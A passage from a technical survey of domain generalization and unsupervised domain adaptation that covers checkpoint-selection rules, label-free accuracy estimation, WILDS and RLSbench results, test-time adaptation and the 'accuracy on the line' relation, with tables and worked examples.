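| Mixup | 69.6 (5) | 66.3 (4) | 71.9 (4) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |

SWAD, a weight-averaging method, came first in all three columns, and ERM stayed in the middle. In the middle column, RSC and CORAL lead ERM by more than two points, a larger lead than any in DomainBed's main results. In the last column, only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh, so those ranks mean little. Yu and colleagues also halved the number of trials and used two test domains at a time on the larger datasets, so pretraining may not be the only reason for the changes.

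### Searching for a better rule

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, choose models by weighing the ordinary loss against the invariance penalty. They report that this rule improved the selected models by at most 10% across three DomainBed datasets. They also describe a simple problem with two training domains where any such rule selects the wrong predictor, because a predictor that isn't invariant has an IRMv1 penalty of zero and a lower ordinary loss than the invariant one. Adding the V-REx penalty as a third score distinguishes the two predictors.

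*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested whether a rule based on differences between training domains would hold up on new datasets. Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS and OfficeHome while looking at the target results, then fixed it before using the 14 domains of TerraIncognita and SVIRO. The rule starts with 64 hyperparameter settings for a standard classifier and keeps the 16 with the best ordinary validation accuracy. From those, it picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out accuracy after subtracting one standard deviation between domains.

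Compared with ordinary validation, the new rule gained 0.10 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. It did better on five target domains and worse on nine. As intended, all 14 of its choices had better robustness scores on the training domains than the settings they replaced, but this improvement did not carry over to the target domains. The experiment covers one small network with short training runs, and the interval does not rule out a modest benefit.

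In Zaveri's development data, ordinary validation already avoids most of the bad settings on VLCS and OfficeHome, which may be why it is hard to improve on. It chose settings that were on average 0.9 points worse than the best of the 64, while the median setting was between 2.8 and 9.5 points worse. Choosing by average leave-one-domain-out accuracy left a larger shortfall of 2.1 points. These are also two of the datasets on which oracle selection barely changed ERM's accuracy in DomainBed.

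Liu and colleagues tried a different criterion, *calibration*, which measures whether a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. They kept the checkpoints whose validation accuracy was within half a point of the best, then ranked them by calibration and by the probability they assigned to the correct labels. In 360 runs on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, selecting checkpoints this way made the predicted probabilities more reliable in the target domain. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with an interval that includes zero.

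The accuracy filter is essential because choosing by calibration alone picked the untrained network in 94% of the OfficeHome runs. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 65 classes is well calibrated because its confidence and accuracy are both very low.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabeled data

A user who has unlabeled images from the target domain can try to estimate each model's accuracy on them. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes estimators based on confidence, agreement between predictions, and changes in how often a model predicts each class. All of them rely on the model being evaluated, so they become less reliable when the domain shift biases its predictions. The paper addresses this by using a separate foundation model.

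Choosing a model by its agreement with the other candidates has a similar weakness. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) applies a criterion that picks the model closest to the consensus of all the candidates. If most candidates rely on color, as they would on Colored MNIST, the consensus will too.

Another approach is to reweight the labeled training data to resemble the target. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* assumes that the label of a given input doesn't depend on the domain. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the input in the source and target domains, this assumption implies

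target risk = average over the source of [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

provided that every target input could also occur in the source. The right-hand side needs no target labels.

Colored MNIST violates the assumption, and the estimate is very inaccurate. Shape and color indicate the same label in 67.5% of the pooled training images but in only 30% of the test images. Reweighting the training images to match that 30% gives an estimated accuracy of 74% for a rule that predicts the label from color and 53% for one that predicts it from shape. Their true accuracies in the test domain are 10% and 75%.

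### Predicting which algorithm will work

Because each algorithm suits only some shifts, Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, tried to predict the best one before training anything on the new data. They resampled existing datasets into hundreds of small tasks with different sizes and imbalances, and ran five algorithms on each: ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling of small groups, undersampling of large groups, and logit adjustment, which requires a wider margin for rare groups. They then trained a small network to predict which algorithms would come within five points of the best. Its inputs are the dataset's size and dimension, the strength of three kinds of imbalance, and a measure of how easily a model can learn the spurious feature.

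| Worst-group error (lower is better) | ERM | Best single algorithm | OOD-Chameleon | Best algorithm for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.8 | 49.8 | 47.7 | 44.9 |
| MetaShift | 47.1 | 40.1 | 39.0 | 36.4 |

These results are for a ResNet-18. Always undersampling gives most of the improvement over ERM, and using the selector adds another one to two points. The selector learned only from CelebA's faces, so its success on MetaShift's cats and dogs means that some of what it learned carries over to other images. A decision tree did almost as well, and its rules are readable. When the shift is severe, it chooses undersampling if data are plentiful and logit adjustment if data are scarce. When the shift is mild, it chooses ERM or oversampling.

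The OOD-Chameleon selector can work without target data because Jiang and Teney built it for subpopulation shift and judged it by performance on the worst group, so the groups that need help can be identified from the training data. There is no such list of groups for a new hospital or camera, and they don't expect the selector to work on kinds of shift missing from its training tasks.

### Untapped gains or an unsolved problem

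Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take the strong oracle results as a sign that better selection rules could raise accuracy. One could go further and suppose that the specialized algorithms can already produce the gains their inventors promised if the right model is selected. One could also argue the opposite, that an algorithm hasn't solved domain generalization if setting its penalty requires target labels, because the problem is defined by the absence of those labels.

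Colored MNIST supports the first reading, since training produced good IRM models and only the selection rule failed to pick them. The other datasets give it little support, because oracle selection helps ERM too. CORAL has the highest average accuracy under oracle selection, at 69.2%, only half a point above ERM. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's oracle average is 3.7 points below ERM's. A better selection rule would probably raise most methods' accuracy without giving the specialized ones much of an advantage, though a search of only 20 settings could have missed their best models.

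The second reading is more convincing given what else the labels could be used for. DomainBed's oracle selects models using about 4,700 labeled images from the reversed domain of Colored MNIST. Anyone with those images could see that color is right 10% of the time, reverse the rule, and score 90%, compared with 58.5% for the IRM models that the oracle selects.

Real images rarely allow such a simple correction, and a user with a few labels might do better to use them for selection than for training. But an accuracy near 60% estimated from 100 labels has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a very bad model but too large to detect a two-point improvement. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried restricting the oracle to a small test sample and gave up because the results varied too much. For now, oracle results are better evidence of what an algorithm can learn than of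 what a user would get from it.

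## Experiments that add unlabeled target data

Perhaps most domain generalization methods only match ERM because they have too little information about the target domain. Unlabeled slides from a new hospital would show some of the ways it differs from the training hospitals, and hospitals collect these slides anyway. If missing information is the main obstacle, methods that train on unlabeled target data should clearly beat ERM.

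### Ways to use unlabeled data

With target data available, the simplest idea is to match source features to target features, as DANN and CORAL were designed to do.

In *self-training*, the model labels the target images and then continues training on these *pseudo-labels*, often only on the confident ones. FixMatch takes the label from a lightly altered copy of an image, trains the model to give a heavily altered copy the same label, and refreshes its labels with every batch. Noisy Student trains one model fully, uses it to label the unlabeled data, and then trains a second model with these labels. Both methods need the early labels to be mostly right, because a model trained on wrong labels learns the same errors, such as mistaking the background for the bird.

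A third approach is to continue pretraining on the target inputs with a task that needs no labels, then fine-tune on the labeled source data. For text, the task is usually to predict hidden words. For images, SwAV trains the network to put altered copies of the same picture in the same cluster.

*Test-time adaptation* leaves training alone and updates the finished model on unlabeled inputs as they arrive.

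### How matching can pair the wrong classes

Suppose 50 of 100 source scans show a tumor, but only 10 of 100 target scans do. The network sends source scans with tumors to point A in its feature space and healthy ones to point B, and the classifier predicts a tumor at A. For the target features to match the source features, half of the target scans must also land at A. Only ten of them show tumors, so at least 40 healthy scans must land there too, and accuracy in the target domain can't exceed 60%. The features would match equally well if A received 50 healthy scans and B received the other 40 along with all ten with tumors, but accuracy would then be 40%.

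More generally, matched features make the classifier flag the same share r of scans in both domains. Its error is at least |r − 0.5| in the source and at least |r − 0.1| in the target, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4.

Even if both domains had the same class proportions, matching their features could pair the wrong classes. If half the scans in each domain showed tumors, the network could give target tumors the features of healthy source scans and healthy target scans the features of source tumors. The features would match perfectly, but the network would get every target scan wrong. Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation extend this point to any method that makes no further assumptions.

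### WILDS with unlabeled data

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. On six of them, the methods trained on unlabeled data from the target domains. The other two, iWildCam and CivilComments, have no such data, so the methods used images from other cameras and additional online comments, respectively. Sagawa and colleagues kept the original benchmark's tuning procedure and, on the image classification tasks and PovertyMap, gave ERM the same data augmentation as the other methods.

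The last column shows SwAV for images and hidden-word prediction for text.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Further pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
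| GlobalWheat | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

ERM has the higher average in 30 of the 35 comparisons. One of the five exceptions is a 0.3-point lead on CivilComments, well within the variation between runs. The other four are from Noisy Student and SwAV, which both lead ERM on Camelyon17 and FMoW. SwAV has the largest lead, 9.4 points on Camelyon17, and its results there also varied much less between runs than ERM's (a standard deviation of 2.0 against 7.4). Its 1.5-point lead on FMoW is no larger than the standard deviation of ERM's runs.

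Feature matching never had the best score. On Camelyon17, DANN scored 13.6 points below ERM, even though DANN trained on unlabeled slides from the test hospital and ERM did not. Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, because every method except CORAL beat ERM when Sagawa and colleagues tested them on DomainNet, with labeled photographs for training and sketches as the target. FixMatch did very well there but scored 11 points below ERM on Camelyon17. They suspect that FixMatch suffers because it changes its pseudo-labels constantly from the start of training, while Noisy Student generates them only after a model has finished training.

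Augmentation alone, including color changes that imitate differences in staining, raised ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0%. SwAV, which used 600,000 unlabeled images from the test hospital, then added a smaller gain.

For some datasets, Sagawa and colleagues also had the true labels of the "unlabeled" examples. Training ERM with these labels raised its score from 34.8 to 58.7 on FMoW and from 32.2 to 44.0 on iWildCam. On FMoW, the best method without the labels gained 3.0 points, compared with 23.9 for ERM with them. Missing information does hold models back, but on these photographs most of it was in the labels.

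### When class proportions change

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of differences in class proportions between source and target on 14 datasets of images, text and tables. They took 56 pairs of source and target domains and resampled the target at five levels of severity, from its original class proportions to heavily skewed ones, with two random draws per level. They trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs. They used no target labels for tuning. Instead, they took the settings specific to each method from earlier papers and used accuracy on source data to decide when to stop training.

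When the proportions changed little or not at all, adaptation often improved on *source-only* training, which is ERM without the target data. At the most severe level of change, every method except Noisy Student tended to do worse than source-only training on images. This affected self-training and test-time adaptation as well as feature matching.

The averages over all severity levels look better for adaptation, but they depend heavily on the type of dataset. Three of the 11 image datasets (DomainNet, OfficeHome and VisDA) involve a change of style, such as from photographs to drawings or from synthetic to real pictures.

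| Average accuracy | Three style datasets | Other eight image datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 54.5 | 74.4 |
| DANN | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| FixMatch | 65.2 | 76.5 |
| Noisy Student | 55.2 | 75.2 |

DANN's whole advantage comes from the style datasets, and FixMatch's shrinks from almost 11 points to 2 outside them. This matches the contrast between DomainNet and WILDS. On Camelyon17, however, DANN beat source-only training by almost 10 points in RLSbench but failed in the WILDS experiments. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the RLSbench figure also covers the training hospitals and the fourth hospital, with varying shares of tumors. Still, DANN's failure in the WILDS experiments may not hold for other implementations.

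Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections that work with almost any adaptation method. The first samples equally from every class, using labels for the source data and pseudo-labels for the target data, so that the classes being matched have similar sizes. The second estimates the class proportions in the target data and adjusts the classifier's outputs to fit them.

In the tumor example, suppose the classifier flags 90% of tumors and 20% of healthy scans in held-out source data, and 27% of all target scans. If q is the share of target scans with tumors, then

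0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.27

which gives q = 10%. A scan to which a classifier trained on balanced data assigns a 60% chance of a tumor then has a chance of 0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 14%. The calculation assumes that tumors and healthy tissue look the same in both domains, so that the 90% and 20% carry over. Real shifts usually violate this to some degree.

Together the corrections often added 2 to 10 points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed results by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. On FMoW, however, they lowered DANN's average from 60.1% to 54.5%, while source-only training scored 69.0%.

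Adjusting the outputs also helps a model trained without unlabeled data. It raised source-only accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1% on CivilComments and from 77.4% to 80.0% on predicting income from census data. The best adaptation methods with corrections reached 89.3% and 80.8%. Most of the value of the unlabeled data on these two tasks came from estimating how common each class was.

### Updating a model while it is in use

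Many image networks contain *batch normalization* layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature and divide by a standard deviation. These statistics normally come from the training data, but BN-adapt recomputes them on test inputs. If a new laboratory's stain makes every slide redder, this can remove the difference without further training. In RLSbench, BN-adapt raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 77.0% to 85.7% but lowered it on FMoW from 69.0% to 65.5%, and its average gain over the 11 image datasets was less than one percentage point. The statistics also depend on the mix of classes in the test data. If most of the slides show tumors, subtracting the new mean removes part of what distinguishes a tumor.

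TENT recomputes the same statistics and then adjusts the layers by gradient descent to lower the *entropy* of the predictions,

−Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the predicted probability of class y. A prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. The objective favors confidence whether or not the prediction is right, and a model that confidently gives every input the same label reaches the minimum of zero.

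*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) shows this failure on batches with little variety. Entropy fell steadily, but accuracy collapsed at two of the three learning rates, which a user without labels could not have detected from the entropy.

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compares ten methods under several kinds of shift and identifies three problems. Good settings are hard to choose because each update depends on the batches before it. The benefit varies greatly with the model being adapted. And no method handles all the common kinds of shift, even with the best settings. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) finds that the ranking of methods changes when researchers choose settings without test labels. Only one method was robust to this choice, and it resets the model to its original state at every step.

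As in domain generalization, part of the apparent progress comes from weak baselines. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that very simple methods, when tuned properly, can match sophisticated ones.

Large pretrained models haven't made adaptation reliable. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tests adaptation on CLIP and SigLIP, two models trained on images and text. On SigLIP, some methods gained 3 to 4% on datasets related to ImageNet, but most failed to beat the unadapted model on fine-grained recognition. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found inconsistent gains and frequent losses on recordings of brain activity, though methods that make no gradient updates were more stable. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) warns that adapted models may collapse when class proportions change severely, a weakness that also appeared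 in RLSbench.

### Spurious correlations and scarce target data

Kim, Jo and colleagues report much larger gains in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (January 2026). From each of Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, they used three groups as the source and the remaining minority group as the target. They compared their method with nine others that adapt to unlabeled target data.

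| Target accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only ERM | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| DANN | 35.8 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| CORAL | 50.9 | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| Best of the nine | 59.0 | 31.8 | 4.4 |
| New method, tuned with target labels | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| New method, tuned without them | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |

Five of the nine scored below ERM on Waterbirds, and all nine did on CelebA.

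The new method draws ten random subsamples of the source data and fits a simple classifier pₖ to each. It assumes that the right labeling rule for the target is some weighted mixture of the ten,

Σₖ βₖ pₖ(y | x)

with weights βₖ that add up to 1, and that the true target inputs lie close to the observed ones in feature space. It then trains a final classifier on the target images to do well against the worst mixture and the worst small displacement of the features. Kim and colleagues tuned the sizes of these two allowances on ten labeled target images per class, and tuned the competing methods in the same way. For the last row of the table they held out parts of the source data instead.

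The design of the test makes these results hard to interpret. Each group combines one label with one background, so every bird in the Waterbirds target is a waterbird on land, and a model that always answered "waterbird" would score 100%. Only 22% of the source images show waterbirds. Matching features pushes a model toward answering "waterbird" for about 22% of the target images, which could explain DANN's loss even if backgrounds played no part. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to spurious correlation, but their experiment doesn't separate that cause from the difference in label proportions. The target accuracies also don't show whether their own classifier can still recognize a landbird.

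The labeled target images would also all have the same label, so tuning on them would favor settings that often predict that label. This can't be the main reason for the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, since most of the gains remain without those labels. The method still fails on Colored MNIST, probably because every classifier fitted to the source data relies on color, and so does every mixture of them.

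Kim and colleagues' experiments on digits are better evidence, because the target samples contained the same number of images of each digit. In the transfer from house numbers to MNIST, with only ten unlabeled images per digit, ERM scored 59.6%, the best older method 66.8%, and the new method 85.1% without target labels. The older methods did better with more data. Across three pairs of digit datasets, they beat ERM in 13 of 21 comparisons with ten images per digit and in 17 of 21 with a hundred.

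### Choosing among adapted models

Choosing a model remains a problem even with unlabeled target data. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained ten adaptation algorithms on 11 shifts between sets of brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images, and saved over 80,000 checkpoints. The best checkpoints, chosen using the target labels, averaged 84.5% and beat source-only training in every case. Xiong and colleagues then tried 13 selection criteria that need no target labels. Even with the best criterion for each shift, which a user couldn't identify in advance, the average was 78.2%.

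They conclude that good adapted models usually exist and that finding them is the harder part. But some of the 84.5% is probably luck. On one pair of brain-scan datasets, the oracle picked from 1,350 checkpoints using about 80 people at a time, and its 93.2% accuracy was measured on those same people. An accuracy near 90% on 80 people has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the highest of so many scores tends to be too high.

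Applying the same label-free criterion to adapted and source-only models is fairer. Xiong and colleagues report both results for eight criteria on this pair. Adaptation scored higher with five of them, by up to 6.8 points, and lower with three, by up to 3.8 points. The highest score was 85.7% with adaptation and 84.7% without it. The comparison favors adaptation because these eight criteria had worked best for choosing adapted models.

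*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, proposes a better criterion. Each of the 13 existing criteria selects one checkpoint per algorithm, and the new rule picks the model whose predictions agree most with the average prediction of those checkpoints. Over seven shifts, it reached 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single criterion and 90.8% for the oracle.

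*Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* reports that its method beat the best competitor on TerraIncognita by 12.4 points, even though only the competitors used oracle selection. The method uses an image generator, whose own training may account for part of the gain.

Labeling a few target images is another way to choose a checkpoint. In the study of 11 medical shifts, the checkpoints that did best on 25 labeled brain scans, or on 5% of the validation images for the other tasks, averaged 79.5%. That is slightly better than using the best label-free criterion for each shift, and it doesn't require knowing which criterion works best. But 5% of a large X-ray collection can be more than a thousand images to label.

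## How accuracy before and after a shift is related across models

Without target labels, a user usually has to choose a model by its accuracy on the training domains. Researchers have studied how well this accuracy predicts performance elsewhere by testing thousands of models on pairs of datasets, one from the training distribution and one from another. On many pairs, the two accuracies rise together so regularly that one almost determines the other. This pattern, called *accuracy on the line*, may explain much of why ERM is hard to beat.

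The evidence is observational. The pattern appears across many trained models, but they are the kinds people usually train, and a new kind might not follow it.

### Reading an accuracy off the line

The line appears after a change of scale. The *probit transform*, Φ⁻¹, turns an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the relation is

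Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset

Suppose the slope is 1 and the offset is −0.5. A model with an in-distribution accuracy of 80% has a probit value of 0.84. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.34, which corresponds to an out-of-distribution accuracy of 63.4%. For a model with an in-distribution accuracy of 90%, the same calculation gives 78.3%. The second model is therefore 10 points more accurate in distribution and about 15 points more accurate out of distribution.

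*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines *effective robustness* as a model's out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy predicted from the line. Relative to the line above, a model that scores 80% before the shift and 68% after it has an effective robustness of 4.6 points. A model that scores 90% before and 76% after has an effective robustness of −2.3 points, even though it is more accurate on both datasets.

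A model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate after the shift, so Taori and colleagues also measure *relative robustness*, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that an intervention causes. Suppose a new training method turned a model with 90% accuracy before the shift and 78.3% after it into one with 80% and 68%. Effective robustness would rise from zero to 4.6 points, but relative robustness would be −10.3 points. A useful intervention needs positive values of both.

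Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that mixing random guesses into a model's predictions can be enough to raise its effective robustness. If the model with 90% accuracy before the shift and 78.3% after it guessed half the time on a ten-class problem, it would score 50% and 44.1%. The predicted accuracy after the shift for a model that scores 50% before it is only 30.9%, so the guessing would add 13 points of effective robustness while making the model much less accurate on both datasets.

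### Thousands of models, few outliers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones and 86 with an intervention meant to make them robust, such as special data augmentation or training on adversarially altered images. They used only the standard models to fit each line relating accuracy before and after a shift.

On ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers collected by closely repeating the original procedure, the line fit almost perfectly, with an r² (the share of the variation it accounts for) of 1.00. The r² was 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. The interventions rarely lifted a model above these lines. Training on far more data sometimes did, but the gains were small. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to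 7.5. One model trained on 300 times as much data as the standard ones had no effective robustness.

Another test used runs of nearly identical video frames and counted a model as correct only if it was right on the hardest frame. On one such dataset, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy between frames than ordinary models did, but were still less accurate on the hardest frame.

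The one clearer success was an adversarially trained model on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Its effective robustness was 22.7 points and its relative robustness was 5.7. Like PACS, ImageNet-R involves a change of style, so the failures on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet may not carry over to every domain generalization benchmark.

Miller and colleagues extended the study to more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors and random forests to vision transformers. Many were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

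| Training data | Test data after the shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photos from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
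| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line relating accuracy before and after the shift, but not off it. Old methods such as nearest neighbors were on the same line as modern networks.

The relation was much weaker for some shifts. On Camelyon17, models that scored 95% at the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the test hospital. Averaging ten runs of each model didn't remove this variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. On CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, R² was 0.44. Miller and colleagues treat this as an exception, but they list iWildCam among the precise trends even though its R² was only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

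Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned fell on the same line as other models for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, but on a different line for iWildCam. CLIP, used without fine-tuning, was slightly above the CIFAR-10.2 line.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Theorems like the one behind DANN limit how far apart a model's accuracies before and after a shift can be. Within those limits, the accuracies of different models could form any pattern, not necessarily a line. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theoretical model in which they do form a line.

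There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The inputs in each class form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with its center at yμ and a standard deviation of σ. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy satisfies

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The shift multiplies the standard deviation by γ and moves the centers to y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these into the formula gives

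Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

Only the last term can move a classifier off the line. It contains the cosine of the angle between θ and a random direction. This cosine is typically about 1/√d, or about 0.003 with 100,000 dimensions, so nearly all classifiers lie very close to a line with slope α/γ. The probit scale also follows from the model, because accuracy on Gaussian data is a bell-curve probability.

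The model can also explain why Gaussian noise breaks the pattern. Suppose one classifier uses a feature whose mean and standard deviation are both 1, and another uses a feature whose mean and standard deviation are both 0.1. Both classifiers are right 84% of the time. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features lowers the first classifier to 76% and the second to 54%, so their accuracy before the shift doesn't determine their accuracy after it. If the noise is instead proportional to each feature's own standard deviation, both can fall to 76%.

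Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 by adding noise with the same covariance as the images. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The crucial assumption is that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifiers. This is reasonable for the small, unplanned differences between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. It fails in Colored MNIST, where the shift reverses the correlation between color and label that most classifiers rely on.

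### What a line would mean for ERM

If all models lie on one rising line, the model with the highest accuracy before the shift also has the highest accuracy after it. The most reliable way to improve accuracy after the shift is then to improve accuracy before it, which is already the goal of ERM with training-domain validation.

A specialized penalty usually lowers in-distribution accuracy, and the linear trend then predicts lower out-of-distribution accuracy too. In the earlier example, lowering in-distribution accuracy from 90% to 88% lowers the predicted out-of-distribution accuracy from 78.3% to 75.0%. A method that loses those two points needs 3.3 points of effective robustness to match ERM.

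A linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift would also help explain why larger networks and better training raise accuracy on unseen domains even when they use no information about domains.

This argument is incomplete, however, because Taori and colleagues' collection contains no domain generalization algorithms, and Miller and colleagues state their conjecture about the line only for models trained by ERM. They say it is unclear whether raising in-distribution accuracy is the only, or even the best, way to raise out-of-distribution accuracy. The measurements make the weak results of specialized methods less surprising, but only direct comparisons can show whether those methods rise above the line.

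The line may also depend on the choice of test data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that it appears because the benchmarks lack harmful shifts in spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages can hide subsets where the relation is reversed.

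### Testing the classical theory on DomainBed

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 models with ERM on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. Accuracy on held-out source data predicted accuracy on the target domain well, but models with similar source accuracy differed considerably in target accuracy.

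They then tested whether the three terms in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem could account for those differences. The terms are the source error, the *divergence* (how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart) and the lowest joint error a single classifier can achieve on both domains. The table shows how well several quantities ranked the models by target error, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The theorem has several versions, and the table uses the one that did best without target labels.

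| Quantity | Rank correlation with target error | Target data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.712 | None |
| Source error + divergence | 0.152 | Unlabeled |
| Source error + divergence + best joint error | 0.509 | Labeled |
| Entropy of the model's predictions in the target domain | 0.734 | Unlabeled |

Adding the divergence to the source error made the predictions much worse. The theorem was correct, and a single classifier could usually do well on both domains, but the domains were easy to tell apart even in the features of models that generalized well. For example, if every target image is a little brighter, a domain classifier can separate the two domains perfectly, while a label classifier that ignores brightness loses no accuracy.

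This weakens the motivation for DANN and similar methods. A model can generalize well even when its features reveal the domain, so removing every difference between domains may discard useful features for no benefit.

Entropy's small lead over source error comes entirely from Rotated MNIST, where its correlation was 0.853, against 0.744 for source error. Source error did better on VLCS (0.625 against 0.557) and PACS (0.732 against 0.662), so ordinary validation was still the better guide for choosing among ERM models for photographs or drawings.

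### Vertical, flat and falling patterns

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts from an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues, who fine-tuned a variety of pretrained networks and found four patterns. All four occur in DomainBed datasets.

| Pattern | Example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | DomainNet, clip art to sketches | The shift is mild |
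| Vertical line | PACS, sketches to photos | Models do equally well in training for different reasons |
| Flat line | DomainNet, infographics to quick drawings | The shift is too severe for any of the models |
| No clear trend | TerraIncognita, one camera location to another | Training leads to many different solutions |

Wenzel and colleagues did not find that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse after the shift. Such a trend is clearly possible, since in Colored MNIST the color rule is more accurate than the shape rule in training but less accurate in the test domain.

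Teney and colleagues looked for a negative relationship between accuracy before and after the shift on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different random seeds, froze the features, and retrained the last layer with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs. For nearly all of the ten networks, the versions with higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the test hospital. Accuracy at the training hospitals varied little, so they also trained 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushes each one to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range and clearly showed the negative relationship, along with a positive one among the weaker models.

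Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this trade-off because of how they sampled models. When Teney's team kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the falling patterns merged into the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported, because differences between the networks hid the trade-off within each one.

Four of five further datasets also showed inverse patterns. In one, the Wild-Time collection of preprint abstracts, the pattern appeared both between methods and between training runs of the same method. Another was Waterbirds, but there the comparison was with worst-group accuracy, which often rises while average accuracy falls when researchers balance the groups.

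On data like these, choosing models by in-distribution accuracy will miss the best ones, but Teney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to identify the models that do well after a shift. Their penalty produced many bad classifiers along with the good ones.

### How noisy labels can reverse the line

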